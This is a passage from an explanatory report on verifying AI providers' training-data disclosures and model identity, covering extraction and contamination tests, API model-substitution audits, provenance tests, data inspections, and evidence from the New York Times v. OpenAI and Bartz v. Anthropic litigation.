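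*Harry Potter* is also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, but they recovered 10% or less of the text in most of their experiments. Extraction failed on all four models for one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*. Most photographers' captions and job seekers' CVs appear on far fewer web pages than *Harry Potter*, so models are less likely to memorise them.

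### How long a match has to be

A short match between a model's output and a known text is weak evidence that the model was trained on that text, because a good language model can often predict the next few words of an ordinary sentence. According to Cooper, researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not contain the matching passage, because a chatbot can repeat the first line of a novel by copying what the user typed.

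Cooper applies both rules to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models detailed plot summaries, collected 100 replies for each excerpt, and counted any match of five words or more with any part of the book. The summaries often contained phrases from the book. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more between the matches and the prompt, but Cooper thinks the summaries could still have revealed much of the wording. Cooper, who also worked on the experiment with the four commercial models, accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine, but disputes the headline percentage, which people involved in lawsuits have wanted to cite.

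Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much length matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and, as controls, 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the exact text.

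| Length of the continuation | Reproduced if in the training data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With these rates in the earlier calculation, a 10-token match raises the probability of use from 50% to about 80%, and a 50-token match raises it to about 95%. The 95% is too low, because the only control passage that the model reproduced at that length turned out to have been in the training data. If the model fails to produce the 50 tokens, the probability drops from 50% to 49.8%.

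The researchers also propose a general rule for deciding when a passage counts as memorised. The tester scores the passage and *N* comparable unused passages by how readily the model produces them, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of unused passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 999 unused passages scores as high as the novelist's, p is 0.001. This gives the test a known false-positive rate, provided the unused passages are comparable to the novelist's. The controls in the Wikipedia experiment were newer than the training texts, which is the kind of comparison Zhang and colleagues criticise. The age difference could affect 10-token matches, but newer subject matter can hardly explain why a model reproduces 50 tokens of one article and almost none of the others. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long passages as sound evidence.

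### Completing text that was not in the data

Extraction has a possible weakness as evidence of what is in the training data, because models sometimes complete text that their developers have removed from it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When they also deleted every passage that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the share dropped to about 1%.

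The leftover completions were fairly unsurprising. After the exact deletion, every sequence the researchers looked up still had near-copies in the data, with a changed word or different punctuation. After the strictest deletion, the remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set out to repeat part of the experiment, notes that many of the passages its model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. The completions were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum for extraction.

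Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-copy has in effect trained on the text, so these cases don't make extraction unreliable. That seems right for a novelist who wants to know whether a provider used her work, but it is less clear for a claim about a particular file or website. A provider could truthfully say it excluded a newspaper's site and still have trained on a blog that copied the newspaper's articles.

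The second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more worrying for disclosure. They took recent passages, including part of a *New York Times* article, and produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. None of the versions shared a long enough run of tokens with the original to count as a copy, but models trained on them could still reproduce the original. When the versions had replaced tokens, this worked even for a model with half a billion parameters. A dishonest provider could therefore train on a disguised text, search its data for the original and truthfully report that it had found no match. An API customer who extracted the text would have better evidence than an inspector who ran that search.

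### Benchmark contamination

Customers often choose a model by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the training data included the questions and answers, which is called contamination, the scores are inflated. Providers sometimes make an exclusion claim, saying they removed benchmark questions from their training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes several ways to test for contamination.

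One test for whether a model trained on a benchmark file compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file would have only a one in 1,000 chance of scoring it higher than all of 999 random shuffles. The reasoning is the same as with a canary, except that nobody had to plant anything. But the test needs token probabilities, and it will probably miss questions that entered the training data one at a time.

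Another method has the model pick the original wording of a test question from among altered versions. A third compares the model's scores on questions released before and after its training ended, though lower scores on the newer questions may only mean that those questions are harder. Customers can use both methods through an API.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) covers a related method, ConStat, which looks for a score that is suspiciously high compared with the model's score on a reference benchmark. This can show that a benchmark overstates what the model can do, but not that the questions were in the training data. A provider may have trained on similar questions it wrote itself, which would inflate the score even if its claim to have excluded the benchmark from training were true.

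Signals of contamination can also be weak or unstable. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research in which small changes in wording changed the result. A customer choosing between models can avoid most of these difficulties by writing its own test questions and keeping them private. The recruitment firm would learn more from testing models on 200 of its own CVs than from trying to prove that a published score was inflated.

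### Which claims outputs can test

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) states that claims about a closed model's training cannot be verified through an API. This is too strong for claims that a particular text was included, since the book experiments left little doubt that certain texts were in the training data, but it is about right for the other kinds of claim.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result supports |
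|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one text | Token probabilities, or many replies from which to estimate them | Inclusion, weakly |
| Dataset inference | Many texts from the dataset and, for most methods, comparable unused ones | Inclusion of much of the dataset, or of overlapping text |
| Canary | A random mark published or uploaded before training | Inclusion, with a known false-positive rate |
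| Extraction | A copy of the text and enough queries | Inclusion of the passages reproduced, strongly if they are long |
| Contamination test | The benchmark, and sometimes token probabilities | Inclusion of the benchmark, or only an inflated score |

Evidence that a model trained on something can also refute a claim that it did not. If a provider says that it did not train on customers' documents but its model completes a canary from one, the claim is very probably false. But no result in the table can establish that a provider left something out. Another experiment by Cooper and colleagues illustrates this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model trained on a known collection of books. They compared four of those books with newer ones by the same authors. By their measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.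 They found practically no sign that it had memorised the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, although that book was also in the training data.

The researchers could also calculate exact probabilities, which many API customers cannot. A customer who could only collect replies would have seen much less. Even 100,000 attempts at each passage would probably have recovered only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

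A claim that a list of training sources is complete is even harder to check. A customer can test whether a model reproduces *The Hobbit*, but can't test for a private archive it has never heard of. One confirmed omission would refute the claim, but the provider may still have omitted something however many attempts to find an omission fail.

Outputs are least useful for checking claims about process. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Opt-outs are a partial exception. A site owner could publish a page containing a canary and instruct crawlers from the start not to visit it. If the canary turned up in a model, somebody must have copied the page against the owner's wishes, though it might have been a data broker rather than the provider.

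Claims about filters are also a partial exception, but their wording often protects the provider. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it filters data "to reduce personal information". A customer who extracted someone's home address would have shown that the filter missed it, but OpenAI's statement would still be true.

The recruitment firm's clients wanted to know whether the model had learned from scraped CVs. The firm could take some long CVs from a public job board, give the model the first few lines of each, and see whether it continued with the rest. If the model reproduced a whole work history that appeared nowhere else online, that would show it had learned from scraped CVs. More likely, it would invent plausible work histories, which would leave the question open because it could do this equally well whether or not the provider had trained it on the job board.

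## Whether the model behind the API is the one described in the documents

A customer who extracts a passage through an API learns about the model that answered, which may not be the one described in the documents. A disclosure describes one version of a model, but the provider may later train that version further, change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or quantise the model (store its weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run). Customers who don't buy directly from the provider also depend on a host, which runs a downloadable model on its own servers, or a reseller, which passes requests to another company's API. Either could substitute a cheaper model and keep the savings.

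Quantisation may make a model worse, but it doesn't change the data the model was trained on. Further training adds data that the documents may not mention. If a host swaps in another model, the documents describe the wrong one. The recruitment firm therefore needs to know which model it is using before it can use any statement about training data.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. *P* is the distribution of replies from a reference copy, such as a Llama model that the tester runs from the weights Meta published. *Q* is the distribution of replies from the API. The null hypothesis is that the two are the same for every prompt *x* in the test:

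H₀: P(reply | x) = Q(reply | x)

1. The tester picks about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects about ten replies to each from both sources.
2. The tester scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. The tester calculates a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

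   distance = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the API replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

4. The tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

Suppose two replies from the reference model match at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the API, but a reference reply and an API reply match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API served the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

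In trials with models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked themselves, the test detected the alteration a median of 77.4% of the time. They then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one host) run by nine companies in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints served something that did not match Meta's weights at either of two common levels of precision. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the replies.

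A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not why. The gap between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was about as large as the gap between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that Perplexity substituted another model. But Perplexity's replies also varied less than the reference replies, which a different sampling setting could explain.

### Honest differences and partial substitution

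Later tests are designed to be harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the API's replies with those of a local copy of the model. It avoids conspicuous patterns of requests, so a dishonest host cannot easily recognise the test requests and send them to the genuine model.

A host could also answer only some requests with a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that even honest hosts choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. A fair test has to allow for these differences. After the researchers adapted the two earlier tests to do this, neither could detect a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

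The paper's own test calculates how improbable each reply is under the claimed model. It adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, since an honest setting would cause one, and then counts the individual replies that remain very improbable. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

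In one of the other settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitution when 10% of the replies came from the older release, and detected it only 7% of the time when 25% did. This is a serious gap, because an older release is an obvious substitute and its developer may have trained it on different data.

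### Fingerprints

A tester who has a trusted source of the claimed model's replies can fingerprint it without access to its weights. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44. Each model gave certain answers much more often than others, and these answers differed between models, so the distribution of answers can identify a model.

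With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. If 5% of endpoints were impostors, only about 40% of rejected endpoints would be impostors. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models.

Fingerprints have been most useful against resellers of closed models, because the official API can serve as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API but about 37% through each reseller. They caution that a fingerprint matching another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test that also covers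 resellers mixing genuine and substitute replies.

The recruitment firm can avoid most of this risk by buying directly from the provider, but then it has no second source to compare with.

### Tracing a model to its parent

Some tests look for a model's parent, the existing model its developer started from. This matters for disclosure because the *Model Documentation Form* requires a provider to tell downstream providers about any earlier general-purpose model it modified. If a provider writes "N/A" but built on an open model, its account of the training data omits everything the parent was trained on. This is a realistic possibility, since Bruckner found a flagship endpoint under a proprietary brand whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

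*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was derived from another. It checks whether the model's outputs are more similar to the suspected parent's than to those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

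*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorise data from late in training better than earlier data. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to texts that the parent trained on later, it probably descends from that parent. The test gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models. However, the tester needs a record of the order in which the parent's developer used the data. *Stemma* (2026) needs nothing from the suspect model except text, but it does need the parent's scores for each possible next token.

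### Why closed models have no reference

Providers of closed models do not release the weights, partly because anyone who had them could run the model without paying. A customer who wants to check the provider's API therefore has no other source of genuine replies to compare against.

| Method | What the tester needs | Use on a closed model bought from its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies from a reference copy | Only to compare the API with its own earlier replies |
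| Rank-based test, *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | None |
| Fingerprinting | Replies from a trusted source | Only to compare the API with its own earlier fingerprint |
| Parent tests | Access to the candidate parent, and for some tests its scores or training order | Can look for an open parent |

The documents do not show whether the model behind the API is the one they describe. Even the AI Office may receive only a web address as evidence of a hosted model's identity, and an address does not show which weights process the requests sent to it.

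One recent test, described in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), works without a reference. It checks whether customers get the level of reasoning effort they paid for, but it does not identify the model. The test compares replies at the paid level with control replies from the same API, and it could confirm the paid level for 20 of 27 models.

### Pinned versions, change notices and repeated tests

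Many providers offer pinned versions, which often have a date in their names and should always lead to the same model. Other names, such as those ending in "latest", move to each new release. A customer who wants the documents to keep applying to the model they use is better off with a pinned version, but still has to trust the provider not to change the model behind the name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested how stable endpoints are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked four companies about the changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot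 distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that needs only a model's text output. They search for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model affects which one it returns. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public notice explained one of these changes. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. A customer who missed the notice would have kept relying on documents for a model they were no longer using.

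Providers also cannot give notice of changes they don't know about. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The simplest check is to repeat a fixed set of questions. In the 2025 experiments, 100 algebra questions were slightly worse than the probabilities at detecting small changes, and asking them hourly would have cost $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for the probabilities. But a weekly run would cost about $2 a year, and a customer that uses its own questions can also see whether a change matters to its product. Suppose the recruitment firm runs 200 test CVs twice on the first day and 6 recommendations differ, which is roughly the model's normal inconsistency. If 30 differ a month later, something has probably changed.

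### Attested inference

Secure hardware could give customers much stronger evidence by signing a statement of which program produced a reply. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this could work for a closed model. The server software is open source, so the customer can check that it correctly calculates a digest of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. The hardware signs the digest, and the weights stay secret. The customer can compare digests from different months to check whether the weights have changed.

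Customers of the leading providers mostly cannot get this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service, and that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers it through its API. According to the paper, the technology is mature enough for providers to comply if a regulator required it within two to three years.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is more sceptical, because customers would have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the scheme would not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a reply would avoid these problems, but in the most efficient earlier system the proof took 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the prompt. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts, which need no special hardware. They show who vouched for a reply, but not which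 model wrote it.

The provider would also need to state the attested digest in the documents. Otherwise, the firm would know that it was still using the same weights, but not that they were the weights the documents describe.

### Updating the documents when the model changes

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to update their documentation to reflect relevant changes, including updated versions of the same model. They must keep each superseded document until ten years after the model went on the market. Downstream providers are entitled to the current information, and signatories must normally provide any further necessary information within 14 days of a request. The form lists the publicly available versions it covers, so the recruitment firm can check whether its pinned version is among them.

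The chapter does not define a relevant change, set a deadline for the update, or require providers to notify customers whenever a model changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat anything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore quantise a model and make it noticeably worse at ranking CVs, and every statement about its training data would still be true. If it trained the model on new data, the provider should update the documents.

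If the firm's test CVs start to produce different results, the firm can ask the provider what changed and whether the documents still apply. It could not tell from the model's replies alone whether the cause was new training data, quantisation or a bug. The tests also cannot show whether the model matched the documents at the start, because an undocumented version served since the first day and never changed would keep producing the same results.

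## What a regulator, auditor or court can confirm from inside

Someone who can open the provider's files can check the training data directly instead of inferring it from the model's replies. The copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other news organisations against OpenAI illustrates the difference. Experts for three groups of plaintiffs sent more than 250 million prompts to OpenAI's models, which reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6% of those plaintiffs' articles, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The plaintiffs could also search OpenAI's datasets, and their experts concluded that the company had trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case, or 58%, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

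Similar access could settle the question the recruitment firm's clients keep asking. An official with the provider's crawl records could look up a job board's address and see whether the crawler had collected CVs from it. A match would answer the question, but if there was none, the official would still need to know whether the records were complete.

### Code, records and staff

A pipeline of programs collects, filters and mixes the training documents. The code shows which folders the programs read, what the filters remove and how heavily the provider weights each source. An inspector can also test a filter. If the provider says it removed personal information, the inspector could run 1,000 invented CVs through the filter and count how many come out with their phone numbers intact.

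Code shows what a program would do if someone ran it. But an engineer may have switched a data filter off for one source, or written it after training had finished, so an inspector also needs the logs of the training run and the history of changes to the code.

Business records can reveal data that nobody mentioned. Storage records show how large each folder is and when someone created or deleted it. Invoices and contracts show what the provider bought. A pirated collection has no invoice, but several million books take up a lot of disk space, and the download may appear in network logs.

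Staff can explain details that the files don't record, such as what a team called a dataset before it had a public description, why the team dropped a source, and whether a copy still exists. An inspector can interview several engineers separately and compare their answers with each other and with the logs.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a provider has a rule against training on CVs, and 0.1% of the documents in its dataset break it. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is:

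P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 3,000 documents, this is 95%. At a minute per document, one person could read the sample in 50 hours. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference, but the rarity of the violations makes a large one:

| Share of documents that break the rule | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

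The inspector has to draw the sample, since a provider could choose 3,000 documents with no violations. The inspector also has to recognise violations. An inspector who misses one violation in five would have a 91% chance of finding at least one in the sample, instead of 95%.

A clean sample suggests that no more than about 0.1% of the documents break the rule, but in a dataset of a billion documents that could still be a million CVs. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether a filter removes most personal information, but not whether the dataset contains none.

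### Why text search misses altered copies

Searching works better than sampling for finding a particular work, but it is hard to decide what counts as a match. According to PPC Land, the *Times* and the Daily News group ask for judgment without a trial only on articles that share a 16-word sequence with OpenAI's copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it.

A light rewrite would fail both tests. For example, the sentence "The minister resigned on Friday after a leaked letter showed she had known about the payments" has 14 three-word sequences. The paraphrase "A leaked letter showed the minister knew of the payments, and she quit on Friday" keeps only two of them ("a leaked letter" and "leaked letter showed"), or 14%. A French translation would normally contain none of them, although a model could learn the same facts from it.

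Lowering the threshold would catch more altered copies, but also more unrelated articles that use the same stock phrases. A program can also search by meaning. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and looks for lists that are close to each other. This can find paraphrases and translations, but it would also match articles by two reporters who covered the same resignation independently, so a person would have to read the matches and decide which are copies.

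OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied the 4.5 million articles that the plaintiffs' experts did not count as used. OpenAI may not have trained on those articles, or the experts' search may have missed the versions it trained on.

The inspector also has to search the right copy of the data. The *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic copied books from a central library into a training set, cleaned them, and converted them into the numbered tokens that the model processes. The library also contained books that Anthropic never chose for training, so finding a book there would be weaker evidence that it was used for training than finding it in the tokenised files.

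### Datasets the provider does not hand over

All of these methods share a serious weakness. The dataset the inspector receives may not be the one the provider trained on, or may be only part of it. Suppose a provider trains on a billion documents, 10 million of which come from a pirate library, and hands over the other 990 million. The inspector could read every document received without finding a pirated book.

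A provider could also hand over a version of the dataset that it cleaned after training. It could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because teams revise their datasets and do not always keep the old versions.

Totals offer a partial check. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

If the records show 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 100 billion parameters, the model processed about 10 trillion tokens. A provider that handed over only 8 trillion would have to explain the difference. The reason could be innocent, such as training on some documents twice.

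This check would miss a small dataset. Books3, a pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded, has 196,640 books. At a guessed 130,000 tokens per book, that is about 26 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of 10 trillion, and the rule of thumb is not that precise. The totals would also match if the provider swapped one dataset for another of the same size. Protocols that tie a dataset to a finished model would address this more directly, if providers could run them on models of this size.

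Until then, an inspector has to look for discrepancies between records that the provider keeps for different reasons, such as the data inventory, training logs, storage records and engineers' messages. An inspector who asks only for the inventory will not notice if a dataset has been left out of it.

### The inspection in the New York Times case

American courts can compel each side in a lawsuit to hand over evidence, a process called discovery. The *Times* sued in December 2023 and two months later asked for documents about the use of its articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect its training data, but said at a hearing in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently.

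According to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), OpenAI then set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts searched the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

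In November 2024, the plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a setup change that the *Times* had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the *Times* should not have been using for storage, and that the *Times* only had to run its searches again. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

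The plaintiffs now say OpenAI could have searched for their articles all along. The magistrate judge had ordered a second deposition of OpenAI's corporate witness, who was poorly prepared for the first. According to the plaintiffs, the witness revealed in April 2026 that OpenAI had already searched for their content, partly through an internal project called Giraffe. The public version of the motion blacks out most of this testimony, so outsiders can't judge how much the earlier searches covered.

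In July 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI for what they call "discovery misconduct" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered that they were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The motion was still pending in September, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

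If the plaintiffs are right, they needed about two years to learn what OpenAI could search for, even with a strong incentive, expert help and a court's backing. A regulator that relied on written answers might never find out. It could save time by asking at the start which searches the provider has already run on its own data, and for the results.

The court has also ordered OpenAI to hand over material that an inspection of datasets would miss. In November 2025 the magistrate judge told OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about deleted training datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL* (2025). Such messages may be the best evidence left once a company has deleted a dataset. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for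 OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 learned much more about where its books came from, and faster. The court's June 2025 order gives dates and numbers. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, in June 2021. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

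Much of the evidence for this came from ordinary business records. Most of the Books3 filenames included the book's title, and Anthropic had downloaded catalogues with titles, authors and ISBNs for the other two collections. Internal messages showed that staff knew the books were pirated and had become less keen to train on them "for legal reasons".

The court found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of all three pirated collections, which the downloads alone do not show. In its account of the facts, the court did not say which released versions of Claude, if any, came from those models.

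Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet that might have answered that question, since it showed the composition of the data for various models. Anthropic took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled. Anthropic also said that it could not count all the copies it had made for training.

The judge held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, because the company knew more than it had put on the record and had to prove its own defence. This is a useful remedy for missing datasets, since a provider that withholds them is at a disadvantage even if they are never found. It also makes the order a slightly less reliable guide to what happened, because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial and the judge therefore had to draw disputed inferences in the authors' favour.

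The judge ruled for Anthropic on the main legal question, holding that training on the books was fair use, but ruled against it for keeping a library of pirated copies.

### What the developers had published

| Public statement | What emerged in court | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) listed two book collections, "Books1" and "Books2" | OpenAI's internal names for them were "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" | Authors' claim |
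| OpenAI writes that its models "are trained on publicly available data" | OpenAI obtained a collection of 1.8 million *Times* articles under a licence limited to non-commercial use | News organisations' claim |
| Anthropic's California disclosure lists public web pages, third parties, users, data-labelling services and internally generated data | Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions more, and trained models on parts of both | Court's account in a ruling before trial |

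*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), which a group of authors filed against OpenAI in September, alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from LibGen in 2018 and again later, and that the company changed the folder names to hide the source. If that is true, it is the clearest case here of a disclosure that misled its readers. Readers of the GPT-3 paper learned that OpenAI had trained on books but could not have guessed where it got them. The original folder names would have revealed the source to anyone who saw them.

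The other two public statements are harder to call false. Anyone could download books from LibGen, so a lawyer might argue that even pirated books were publicly available. OpenAI gives more detail in its brief than on its website. It says in the brief that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl and built new datasets from many other websites, some of which included news articles.

Anthropic's disclosure could also be accurate, depending on which models trained on the pirated books. But the court had made the downloads and the scanning programme public six months before the law took effect, so Anthropic could have mentioned them without revealing a secret.

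Lawsuits are an expensive and incomplete way to get this information. The plaintiffs look for their own works, so nobody in either case set out to check a complete list of sources. Much of the evidence also stays confidential. Even the number of books that OpenAI allegedly took from LibGen is blacked out in the public briefs. A customer choosing a model in 2026 learns little about the current versions from either case.

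### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office can demand training records and send experts to evaluate a model, but it has not announced comparing any provider's summary with the underlying data. Private organisations that assess safety have recently gained more access than any other outsiders.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

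METR will publish its assessments of risk. Anthropic says it cannot make some information public, such as commercially sensitive "compute or training information", but that it gives evaluators deep access instead, so METR's staff may see some details of the training data. But Anthropic has asked them to report on the risks of building its models, and there is no sign that anyone has asked them to check its training summary. An evaluator might check whether Anthropic had filtered instructions for making weapons out of the data, but would have no reason to check whether the data included novels.

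Even if evaluators checked a summary, they might not be free to publish the result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence only weeks earlier. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

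*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One of the two sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

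These terms may be workable for safety evaluations, because an evaluator can explain that a model helps with cyberattacks without revealing how the company trained it. They would be a bigger problem for training data, because developers call the names of their sources a trade secret. A company could remove every name from the report, and readers would learn only that the evaluator had looked. To check a public summary, the evaluator would need at least the right to publish a conclusion, such as "we found a large source that the summary omits", without the company's approval.

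Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters. An evaluator who reports an embarrassing omission might not be hired again.

### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

Two newer commitments will bring in more auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

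In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

Neither the accord nor SB 315 appears to cover the accuracy of training disclosures. The accord's reported terms concern safety teams and internal controls. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so auditors under SB 315 will probably check whether a company follows its own framework. They could examine training data where it affects safety, for instance if a company's framework includes a promise to keep dangerous biological data out of training. The audit would not normally cover a list of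 scraped domains or a claim about opt-outs.

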